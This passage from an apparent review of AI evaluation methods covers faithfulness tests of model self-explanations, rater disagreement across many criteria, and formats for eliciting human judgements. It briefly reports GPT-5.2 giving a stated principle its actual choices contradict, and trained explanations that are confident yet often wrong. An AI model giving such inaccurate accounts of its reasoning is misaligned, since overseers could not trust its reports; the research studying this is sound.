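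Other failures came from the model or the tests. One annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying" to show that two descriptions of a man on a couch conflicted. Those two words are enough for a person, but their sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned the contrast. In another case, the model classified even a blank comment as harmless, so highlighting nothing had a sufficiency of 0.97.

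The comprehensiveness figures of 0.3 to 0.5 are also not as low as they seem, because a model that sees no text still has to divide its probability between the possible labels. If its confidence in an answer falls from 95% to 50% when all the text is removed, no rationale for that answer can be expected to score much above 0.45. Carton and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each score with the effect of removing all the text. They also found that lower confidence need not mean worse answers. On one reading test, sufficiency was 0.85, but RoBERTa was more accurate with the highlighted sentences alone than with the full text.

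These results show that the words that justify a label to a person may not be the words that influenced a particular model's prediction. They don't show that people were wrong about the texts. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales should not automatically be treated as a gold standard.

Tests that remove words are harder to interpret with current language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still recognise the sentiment of a review after every emotional word is removed, and that removing a comma can change its answer. Neither result clearly shows whether what was removed mattered in the original text.

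Brandl and Eberle used a similar test, covering up highlighted words and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The models' highlights were at least as faithful as people's, especially for the first tenth of the words covered. This held even in a forced-labour category where the models' agreement with human highlights was low (kappa of 0.12 to 0.17). People tended to highlight personal stories, while the models tended to highlight facts, places and figures. If the test is sound, marking these models down for disagreeing with people would penalise the more accurate account of their decisions.

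### What a mismatch with people can reveal

Checking whether a model's reasons agree with human ones is still useful. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images where the colour always matched the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both models scored at least 98% on test images where the colour matched the digit, so accuracy did not reveal that one of them was relying on the square.

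The saliency maps distinguished the two models. The most influential pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of images for the sound model and in 4.8% for the faulty one. When Bang and colleagues made the colours random, the faulty model's accuracy dropped to 46%. They could have used this test to find the fault from the start, but only if they had already suspected the square. Comparing a model's explanations with human reasons requires a person to say what should matter, which is usually easier than listing everything that should not.

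The smile detectors show that a low score can mislead. The biased model's top pixel was never on the mouth, but the unbiased model's was there in only 26% of photographs. Bang and colleagues then trained three more models on unbiased photographs, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. The top pixel was on the mouth in 84% of cases for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied mainly on the nose. If the mouth were the only standard, the third model would look almost as bad as the biased model, which relied on hair colour. People can also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes, so a low score is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that it is faulty.

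A high overlap score can mislead too, because a model may use the part of the image that shows an apple and still recognise it only by its redness. Scores also depend on the saliency method. Across nearly 200 image models, one method gave scores of 0 to 0.2 and another gave 0.1 to 0.6.

This use of human reasons also assumes that the saliency map is faithful. If it is, a mismatch reveals something about the model. If the model wrote the explanation itself, a good match may show only that it can predict what people would say.

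The other argument for human-like explanations is that they help users. Jin and colleagues found that neurosurgeons preferred an explanation that missed part of a tumour to one that highlighted healthy tissue, because they could make sense of the one that missed part of the tumour. Users can more easily check familiar reasons against what they already know, and Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as an intermediate step in verifying a decision or finding a bias.

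An explanation can be easy to accept without helping someone understand the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding directly with 1,150 participants, who studied a model's decisions with or without saliency maps and then predicted its decisions on new images without maps.

One model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background. By the third session, people who had seen no explanation maps predicted its answers correctly 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had seen the best maps. The maps helped by showing that the model used the snow or grass, but a score based on overlap with the animal would have penalised them for this. Maps also helped people predict the answers of a model that classified leaves, but gave no clear benefit with one that often misclassified everyday images.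 Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help, so an evaluator who cares about usefulness has to test it on people.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Colin and colleagues' participants had to learn a model's general rules. Researchers can also test a single explanation by asking whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed version of the same question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

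1. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer.
2. The predictor then sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again.
3. The researchers compare both predictions with what the model actually answers.

Checking a model's explanation against its behaviour doesn't require anyone to decide what a good reason looks like. If the model's explanation is that a patient's age determined its diagnosis, changing the age should change the diagnosis more often than a predictor without the explanation would expect.

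Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in one or two facts. Five other language models acted as predictors. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivered:

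gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation could produce such a gain just by being sensible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's reports with observers' guesses.

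| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But another model's explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of it reflects reasons that an outsider could guess. The small difference between the gains from the two kinds of explanation is better evidence of self-knowledge.

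Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and its stated reason was a preference against taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Many people would accept the stated principle, so a comparison with human reasons could easily have given the explanation a high score.

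The test assumes that the changed questions are relevant to the explanation and don't require much other knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and its explanation is that it compared their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, someone also needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. The test also assumes that the model answers consistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach a gain of only 78% for one Qwen model, because the model's answers varied from run to run. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

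The result also depends on who makes the predictions. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

However, the benefit may not extend beyond simple classification. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

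### Reporting weights that researchers built in

A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation identified the cause, since a different reason might have led to the same prediction. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got closer to the cause by giving models priorities that the researchers had chosen.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 of each decision-maker's choices. The training examples did not include the weights.

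Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A model that gave the reasons most people would give could therefore do no better than chance overall.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers first had each model make new choices and estimated its weights from them, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had chosen. The researchers then asked the models for their weights directly, in separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices.

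| Correlation of reported weights with those estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the true weights of half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not set, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had therefore learned more than how to reproduce weights from the experiment.

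This test still assumes that a weighted sum describes how the model chooses. The researchers also estimated each set of five weights from only 50 choices, or 100 for the new decision-makers, so some of the apparent errors in the reports may be errors in the estimates. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether training a model to choose in a certain way also trains it to describe itself that way, without introspection. An auditor cares more about whether a report is accurate than how the model arrived at it, but if the accuracy is a side effect of this training, the model might not accurately report preferences it acquired in another way.

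Like Morris and colleagues, the researchers asked about each attribute by name, so the experiment did not test whether a model would mention an influence they had not named.

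## What happens as the number of dimensions grows

Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues had nine attributes to weigh when choosing homes. People who rate AI outputs can have many more. Someone judging a research report written by a model may have to consider its accuracy, coverage, sources, clarity and length, and the report may contain hundreds of claims. Extra dimensions give raters more to disagree about, and may also lead them to overlook some dimensions or weigh others wrongly.

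### Why comparisons turn into trade-offs

Two calculations illustrate how extra dimensions can produce disagreement even among careful raters. Both use imaginary raters and outputs.

Suppose two answers differ on d attributes, the attributes are independent, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one on any of them. The first answer is better on everything with probability (1/2)^d, and so is the second. Therefore

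probability that one answer is better on everything = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d)

When one answer is better on every attribute, raters who value all the attributes should all prefer it. Otherwise, the choice is a trade-off that depends on how much weight each rater gives each attribute.

| Attributes | One answer better on all, independent attributes | One answer better on all, attributes correlated at 0.5 |
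|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

With ten independent attributes, nearly every comparison is a trade-off. Correlation weakens the effect, because an answer that is better on one attribute is then likely to be better on others. (The last column assumes normally distributed attributes, for which the probability is 2/(d + 1) when every pair correlates at 0.5.)

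The second calculation shows how often two raters will resolve such trade-offs differently. Suppose each rater adds up the attributes using fixed weights and never makes a mistake. A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with one direction for each attribute. If the attributes are independent, normally distributed and equally variable,

share of pairs on which the raters disagree = angle between their arrows / 180°

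If one rater cares twice as much about accuracy as about tone, and another does the reverse, their arrows are 37° apart and they disagree on about 20% of pairs. Disagreement drops to 12% if the two qualities correlate at 0.5, and rises to 33% if they correlate at −0.5, as completeness and brevity might.

For raters whose weights are random but always positive (drawn from a half-normal distribution), disagreement averages 17% with two attributes and approaches 28% as the number of attributes grows. It levels off because all raters agree that more of each attribute is better. Two raters who disagree on 28% of pairs have a kappa of about 0.44. An evaluator could easily mistake this for carelessness, even though both raters would repeat every choice if asked again.

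Real qualities can be strongly or weakly correlated. *DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models that produce the storyboards, images and video for short dramas, scoring them on broad qualities such as visual quality and consistency between shots. In its published averages for seven image models on four qualities, one model beat the other on every quality in 13 of 21 pairs. If the qualities were independent, we would expect two or three such pairs. Among six video models scored on five qualities, it happened in only 2 of 15 pairs, where independence would give about one. An automated judge produced these scores, so they may not reflect how people would see the models. But they suggest that choosing between video models usually involves a trade-off between qualities, while choosing between image models often does not.

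An overall score can hide such a trade-off. Two of the image models differed by only 0.02 points out of 5 overall, but one was 0.39 points ahead of the other on following instructions and 0.60 points behind on physical plausibility.

People who think they have the same approach can also disagree because they weight factors differently. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked two stockbrokers to rate 128 imaginary companies described by 11 factors. One broker had recruited the other because they chose stocks in a similar way, and had picked the 11 factors as the minimum needed for a recommendation. Their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

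Slovic found that one broker relied more on charts of price and trading volume, and the other on earnings and profit margins. The factors and their combinations explained about 79% of the variation in one broker's ratings and 85% in the other's. Even if all the remaining variation was random error, correcting for it would raise the correlation between their ratings only to about 0.39, so most of the disagreement came from how the brokers used the information.

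The brokers also seem to have used fewer factors than they intended. Only six factors had a clear effect of their own on the ratings of the broker who had chosen all 11, and seven did for the other broker. Slovic suggests that 11 may have been too many to use at once, although some factors mattered in combination with others, and 128 ratings could miss small effects.

### Whether people find the right weights

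Disagreement over weights is not an error if the question is which answer someone prefers. When there is a correct answer, some weights are better than others, and psychologists use the lens model of judgement from cues to measure how close people come to the better ones. For example, a programmer might estimate how many bugs a model's code contains from its length, its comments and the results of a few tests.

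Researchers fit two formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the person's judgements. The lens model equation then divides accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth, into parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the person weighs the cues as they should.
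- Re, or predictability, measures how well the cues predict the truth.
- Rs, or consistency, measures how closely the judgements follow the person's own formula.
- C measures what the judgements and the truth share that the formulas leave out, such as a cue the researcher didn't record.

If C is zero and the other three are all 0.8, accuracy is only 0.51.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used this equation to combine five decades of research. They found 78 papers with the necessary statistics, covering 259 task environments, meaning particular judgement tasks or experimental conditions. On average, 19 people took part in each environment and made 88 judgements each, for almost 320,000 judgements in total. They averaged the results within each environment, then compared environments with different numbers of cues.

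| Number of cues | Environments | Matching (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 69 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Three | 90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| More than three | 97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

With more than three cues, people's weights were further from the right ones, but people followed their own formulas as closely as before. A panel of evaluators could therefore apply the wrong weights to a complicated output without becoming less consistent.

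The results for accuracy are less clear. Accuracy fell from 0.63 with two cues to 0.55 with three. Worse weights cannot explain this drop, because matching was the same. It may come from C, which averaged 0.07 with two cues and zero with three, partly because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero where a paper gave no figure. The difference between 0.55 and 0.51 was not statistically significant.

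The fall in matching may not be entirely due to the number of cues either, because the tasks differed in other ways. All 48 field studies had more than three cues, compared with 24% of the laboratory studies. Tasks with more cues also more often had correlated cues. The calculations above suggest that correlated cues should make the exact weights matter less, but matching was lower when cues were correlated, even after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the number of cues. That result was significant with one statistical method and narrowly missed significance with another. The figures also group together all tasks with more than three cues, so they do not show whether judgement keeps getting worse between five cues and 50.

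In controlled experiments for the dissertation *Effect of Cue Cardinality, Cue Representation and Judgment Options on Human Judgments*, Aggarwal found no evidence that the number of cues affected people's judgements. A simulation in the same dissertation suggested that the lens model's statistics are themselves insensitive to the number of cues.

Two of Karelaia and Hogarth's other comparisons bear on rating AI outputs. In tasks with more than three cues, accuracy was 0.62 when people had to find or estimate the cues themselves and 0.46 when the researcher supplied the values. Raters who read an essay also have to find the cues themselves, so figures from tasks with supplied values may understate their accuracy. However, accuracy was 0.60 in tasks that let people learn over several rounds and 0.44 in those that did not, and few raters get such practice with the correct answers.

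People were most accurate when all the cues deserved equal weight (0.66), and least accurate when each cue mattered more than all the lesser ones combined (0.51). The second pattern fits many safety judgements. One dangerous dose in a medical answer should outweigh its clarity, tone and completeness combined, and a rater who gives each quality a similar weight will let the answer pass. Hiring experts may not help, because their weights were no better than those of novices, although they applied them more consistently once differences between tasks were taken into account.

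The meta-analysis covers papers from 1954 to 2006, and most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with a few numerical cues. The papers show that people can misjudge the weights of cues while remaining consistent. None of the experiments tested whether the effect is the same size in people who rate AI outputs.

### Whether extra information overloads people

An extra cue can help by providing information or hurt by taking up attention. *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?* (Handzic, 2001) tested which effect was stronger. 28 graduate students decided how much ice cream a shop should make on each of 30 days. Half saw one useful cue and half saw three (temperature, sunshine and number of visitors). The best formula explained 66% of the variation in sales with one cue and 87% with three, so the second group could have done much better than the first.

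Students with three cues predicted sales worse than students with one. With one cue, their errors were 0.94 times as large as those from assuming that each day's sales would equal the previous day's. With three cues, their errors were 1.15 times as large, so they would have done better to ignore the cues and make that assumption.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because Handzic treated the 420 decisions in each group as separate observations when they came from only 14 students. Handzic also reports that students with three cues used their information less efficiently. Their errors were 4.0 times those of the best formula, compared with 2.7 times for students with one cue. That ratio rose by 48%, but on a rough calculation it would have risen by about 60% if the students' errors had stayed the same size, because the best formula is more accurate with three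 cues.

Other experiments gave mixed results. Handzic's review cites one in which students predicted baseball results more accurately when they had more information, and another in which loan officers predicted bankruptcies better with a moderate amount of information but gained nothing from a large amount. In a study of clinical judgement, extra information increased confidence without improving accuracy. In a study of company earnings forecasts, it increased confidence and made the forecasts worse. Evaluators therefore have reason to be wary of raters who feel surer of a verdict after reading more about an output.

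The best evidence against a sharp limit comes from *Beyond the breaking point?* by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019). They asked people to choose between imaginary US Senate candidates, or between hotel rooms, described in a table. Every table had four core attributes, such as a candidate's party, and some also had up to 35 filler attributes.

The choice of fillers mattered because a new attribute can change people's choices for good reasons. For example, voters may use a candidate's party to guess the candidate's view on same-sex marriage, and rely on party less when the table states that view. The researchers therefore ran a preliminary study to find attributes, such as the name of the candidate's elementary school, that people could not guess from the core ones. If core attributes lost influence when these fillers were added, it was probably because people were paying less attention.

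The core attributes lost little influence as fillers were added. Choices became somewhat harder to predict, but even with 35 fillers, people consistently used attributes such as policy positions and the view from the room. The researchers had registered the design in advance, and the result held in samples from two survey companies, although the decline was slightly larger in one.

This experiment mainly shows that people can ignore irrelevant details in a labelled table. It doesn't show that they can weigh 39 relevant ones, and nobody can tell whether people used the right weights when choosing between imaginary hotel rooms. In the ice cream experiment, all three cues were useful and people had to combine them. The difference between ignoring details and combining them may explain much of the conflict between the two results. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on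 Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) draws a similar distinction for rubrics, where the load on a rater depends on how many criteria there are and how much the rater must consider them together. Ten separate yes-or-no checks may be easier than weighing three qualities against each other.

### Many criteria, few impressions

Evaluators of AI outputs often try to avoid a difficult overall judgement by asking raters to score each criterion separately. This helps only if raters can judge each criterion independently of the others.

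Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that raters struggled to keep criteria separate. Three evaluators scored answers from four chatbots on a long list of criteria, including correctness, depth, relevance, consistency and bias, and explained their scores. Two analysts then compared the explanations with the criteria. In the first round, they found that evaluators had confused 11 criteria with others. For example, explanations of correctness scores were about depth, bias or consistency.

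The researchers conclude that evaluators had reduced the criteria to a few general impressions, such as how complete, clear and natural an answer seemed. They liked longer answers with more references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. Removing the criteria's names from the form and leaving only the questions did not end the confusion. When three evaluators judged the relevance of an answer about a train journey, one gave it the lowest score because it lacked a schedule, another gave it a middling score because it lacked a timetable and prices, and the third gave it the highest score without comment.

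The study is a close reading of a few people's comments, so it does not measure how common the problem is. The evaluators and analysts were on the same research team, and the analysts had to infer what each evaluator meant. Some of the confusion was reasonable, because "entailment", "agreement" and "consistency" overlap in meaning. The prompts changed between rounds along with the forms, so the study cannot show whether a shorter list would have worked better.

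In psychology, a halo effect occurs when a general impression of something affects the scores for its separate qualities. The study by Hosking and colleagues provides strong evidence of one, as its crowdworkers marked more factual errors in responses that did not fit the prompt.

Correlations between scores are weaker evidence. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analysed ratings of 776 conversations with seven models and found that scores for response quality and task completion correlated at 0.79. A halo effect could cause this, but so could the fact that good responses usually complete the task. Either way, the second score adds little. If every pair of nine criteria correlated at 0.8, averaging all nine would reduce variation only about as much as averaging 1.2 uncorrelated criteria.

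People's scores for different qualities can also be only weakly correlated. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.4 among nine qualities in 604 evaluations, apart from a strong one between efficiency and speed of response. The researchers take this as evidence that the qualities are distinct, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. If each score had a reliability of 0.3, scores for the same quality under two names would correlate at 0.3. Evaluators need to know each score's reliability to tell distinct judgements from noise.

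The short-drama benchmark shows how low that reliability can be. Shi and colleagues divided quality into 63 dimensions across six kinds of output, from storyboards to finished dramas, and each kind of output had its own four to 20 dimensions. Three annotators scored each of 5,569 items. They worked from written descriptions of all five score levels, had to name a specific fault whenever they gave less than full marks, and spent a median of 23 minutes on an item.

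The researchers measured agreement by correlating each annotator's score with the other two annotators' average. The table compares agreement on the composite score with the mean agreement on individual dimensions, calculated from the published figures.

| Output | Dimensions | Mean agreement on one dimension | Agreement on the composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | 8 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Single image | 15 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
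| Images for a whole episode | 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Single video shot | 20 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Video for a whole episode | 10 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Finished short drama | 6 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Agreement on individual dimensions ranged from 0.47 for the quality of speech to −0.02 for whether a storyboard avoided unnecessary additions. Two annotators' scores for unnecessary additions don't help predict the third's, so such a score is close to useless as a standard for a single storyboard.

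Agreement did not fall steadily as the number of dimensions rose. Annotators agreed more about single video shots, which they rated on 20 dimensions, than about storyboards, which had eight. But storyboards are text, shots are video, and different annotators rated them, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of dimensions. A better test would have some raters use three criteria and others use 12 to judge the same outputs, some of which have known faults.

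In all six cases, annotators agreed more on the composite score than they did, on average, on the individual dimensions. Combining scores cancels some of their random errors, which would raise agreement, but a shared general impression could also raise it. The composite does not appear to be a simple average of the dimensions, since the storyboard dimensions average 3.90 and the composite is 3.51.

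*VABench* (2026), a test of AI agents' spatial abilities, also found that the overall score was steadier than the scores on individual criteria. Three annotators judged the agents on nine criteria. The researchers compared majority voting with a rule that all three annotators had to agree that an agent had met a criterion, and with a rule that one annotator was enough. The average over all nine criteria moved by at most 6.25 percentage points between the rules. But on one criterion, Claude Opus 5 led under majority voting and GPT-5.6 Sol led when the vote had to be unanimous. Comparing models on a single criterion therefore takes more raters than ranking them overall.

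### Long outputs

In a long output, the dimensions may be separate claims or steps that a rater has to check one by one. Suppose a report contains ten errors, and a rater catches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The rater will catch nine on average, but will catch all ten with probability

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If the rater catches each error independently with probability 0.7, the chance of finding all ten is under 3%. If most misses instead come from raters who skim, a careful rater may find everything, and the chance of a complete list is higher, up to 90% in the first example.

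Some verdicts get easier as reports get longer, though. If one error is enough to fail a report, a rater who catches each error with probability 0.9 will almost certainly fail a report with ten errors. But long reports without errors are harder to judge correctly. A rater who wrongly objects to 5% of correct claims will pass a flawless 100-claim report only 0.6% of the time.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how well specialists check long research reports written by AI models. The specialists were PhD-level researchers with at least one first-author paper in the relevant field. They proposed the research questions and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among those the specialists checked, and told them that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims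 correctly.

This hidden set had four unsupported claims for every supported one, and most of the errors had been planted in sentences from real reports. Someone who rejected every claim would therefore have scored 80%. Unless some of the specialists' mistakes were about what kind of problem a claim had, they caught between 51% and 76% of the unsupported claims. The lower figure assumes they were right about every supported claim, and the higher figure assumes they were wrong about all of them. At 76%, the chance of catching ten errors out of ten would be about 6%.

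These are direct tests on model outputs, and the specialists had the right background. But the result doesn't separate the effect of the reports' length from the effect of the claims' difficulty, since checking even a single claim can take hours. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to give specialists the same claims with and without the rest of the report.

Dividing a long output into parts makes some qualities easier to judge and others harder. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts assessed clinical answers several paragraphs long. When they marked smaller parts of an answer instead of rating it as a whole, their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.74 to about 0.9 on correctness but fell from 0.71 to about 0.3 on relevance. A likely reason is that a sentence can be correct or incorrect by itself, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

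### When direct judgement could beat a large search

Most of this evidence suggests that human judgement becomes less dependable as the number of dimensions grows. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that human judgement can also become more valuable, because an automated substitute may get worse even faster.

Liang imagines someone looking for a partner, an employee or a therapist. He represents each person as a point in a space with one dimension per personality attribute, and the best match is the person closest to the searcher. The searcher can meet a few people and choose the closest, or use a platform that compares AI imitations of everyone. The platform can compare any number of candidates, but each imitation contains random errors.

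Because of those errors, even a perfect match between two imitations leaves some distance between the real people, so meeting enough people in person is always better than using the platform, however many candidates it has. With one attribute and small errors, 17 people are enough. Liang proves that two are enough when there are sufficiently many attributes. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates on the platform, meeting two people became the better option at about 150 attributes.

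The advantage is tiny, however. With k attributes, the average distance to a randomly chosen person is k/(k + 1), where 1 is the greatest possible distance. Meeting two people and choosing the closer one reduces this by

k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1))

At 150 attributes, the distance falls from 0.993 to 0.990. The platform does slightly worse, but neither method is much better than picking someone at random.

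The result also depends on how the errors change as attributes are added. Liang keeps the error on each attribute the same size, while the model's geometry makes people differ less on each one. At 150 attributes, the combined error variance of two imitations is about 15 times the real variance between people on an attribute. If the errors shrank in proportion to the differences and stayed smaller than them, an unlimited platform would still win with many attributes.

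Liang also assumes that people perceive compatibility perfectly when they meet, no matter how many attributes are involved. This is most plausible when people judge what they themselves like, because someone can know that they enjoy a person's company without being able to list the reasons. A user who picks the chatbot reply they would rather receive is in a similar position, although repeated ratings show that such choices are not always consistent. The assumption is less plausible for a physician judging whether a reply is medically correct, because the physician has to infer the answer from cues and can weigh them wrongly.

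## Which ways of eliciting judgements work better

Evaluators who need a dependable judgement of a complicated output can ask a rater to score it alone or next to others, mark its errors, check its claims one at a time, revise a judgement after seeing colleagues' views, or work with help from an AI model. Most trials of these methods measured agreement, and far fewer compared the judgements with correct answers.

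Agreement among raters can rise for bad reasons. A narrow rubric can leave out what matters, and a persuasive assistant can lead all the raters into the same error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives an example of the first problem. Researchers who sorted television programmes by type of violence focused on getting their coders to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

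### Scoring one output or comparing several

Scores are unstable partly because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of outputs. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts chose between two outputs at a time, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

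The best direct comparison of ways to elicit judgements comes from machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same translations in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in every format.

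| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement between raters rose a lot in only one case, but the side-by-side format made raters much more consistent in marking errors that two translations shared. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. There was no answer key, but a review of 50 passages from one system found many accuracy errors that raters had marked only in the side-by-side format.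 The raters did the one-at-a-time task in 2023 and the other tasks in 2024, so extra experience may explain some of the improvement.

Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less. It gave the same order as the other formats for nine of the ten pairs of systems, and the difference in the remaining pair was small enough to be chance.

Showing raters more outputs at once saves time, but they may also look less closely. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators one to four Japanese translations at once. The translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

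| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Average gap between two raters' scores | Average gap between one rater's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 54 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The researchers recommend showing raters three translations at once. Compared with showing one, this cut the time by 31% and made raters agree more with each other, though they were no more consistent with their own earlier scores. But raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors and gave every system a higher score, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether raters had stopped marking trivial faults or started missing real ones.

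A smaller trial in the same paper tested changes that any evaluator can make. The researchers described in writing what each range of scores meant, limited scores to steps of five and added a tutorial. The average gap between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and raters marked more errors (3.5 per passage, up from 2.8) but took 11% longer.

Best–worst scaling is a compromise between scoring and choosing. The rater sees four outputs and names the best and the worst. Those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Over many such sets, each output's score is

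(times named best − times named worst) / times shown

In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with rating scales by having people judge the emotional tone of about 3,200 words and phrases. For the same number of judgements, best–worst scaling gave more repeatable scores. But words and phrases are quick to read, and the advantage may disappear when a rater has to keep four long reports in mind.

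All comparisons rank outputs without showing how good any of them is. If two medical answers are both dangerous, a comparison still favours one of them. People can also prefer the option they perform worse with. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu to a one-level menu, although they were faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level menu. Comparisons are therefore best for ranking similar outputs on qualities such as style, and an evaluator who needs to know whether an output is good enough has to ask that directly.

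### Marking errors: one sentence, several scores

Instead of asking for an overall impression, evaluators can ask raters to find specific faults. The standard method in translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A trained rater highlights each error, gives it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and calls it major or minor. A formula then produces the score:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

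*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". "Eingegeben" means entered in the sense of typing something in. German needs a different verb for going into a place, and that verb takes "bin" instead of "habe".

The sentence contains one mistake, which affects two separate words. A rater who marks one major error scores the sentence −5, and a rater who marks each word as a major error scores it −10. If they think the mistake is minor, the scores are −1 and −2. Four raters could notice the same mistake and give four different scores.

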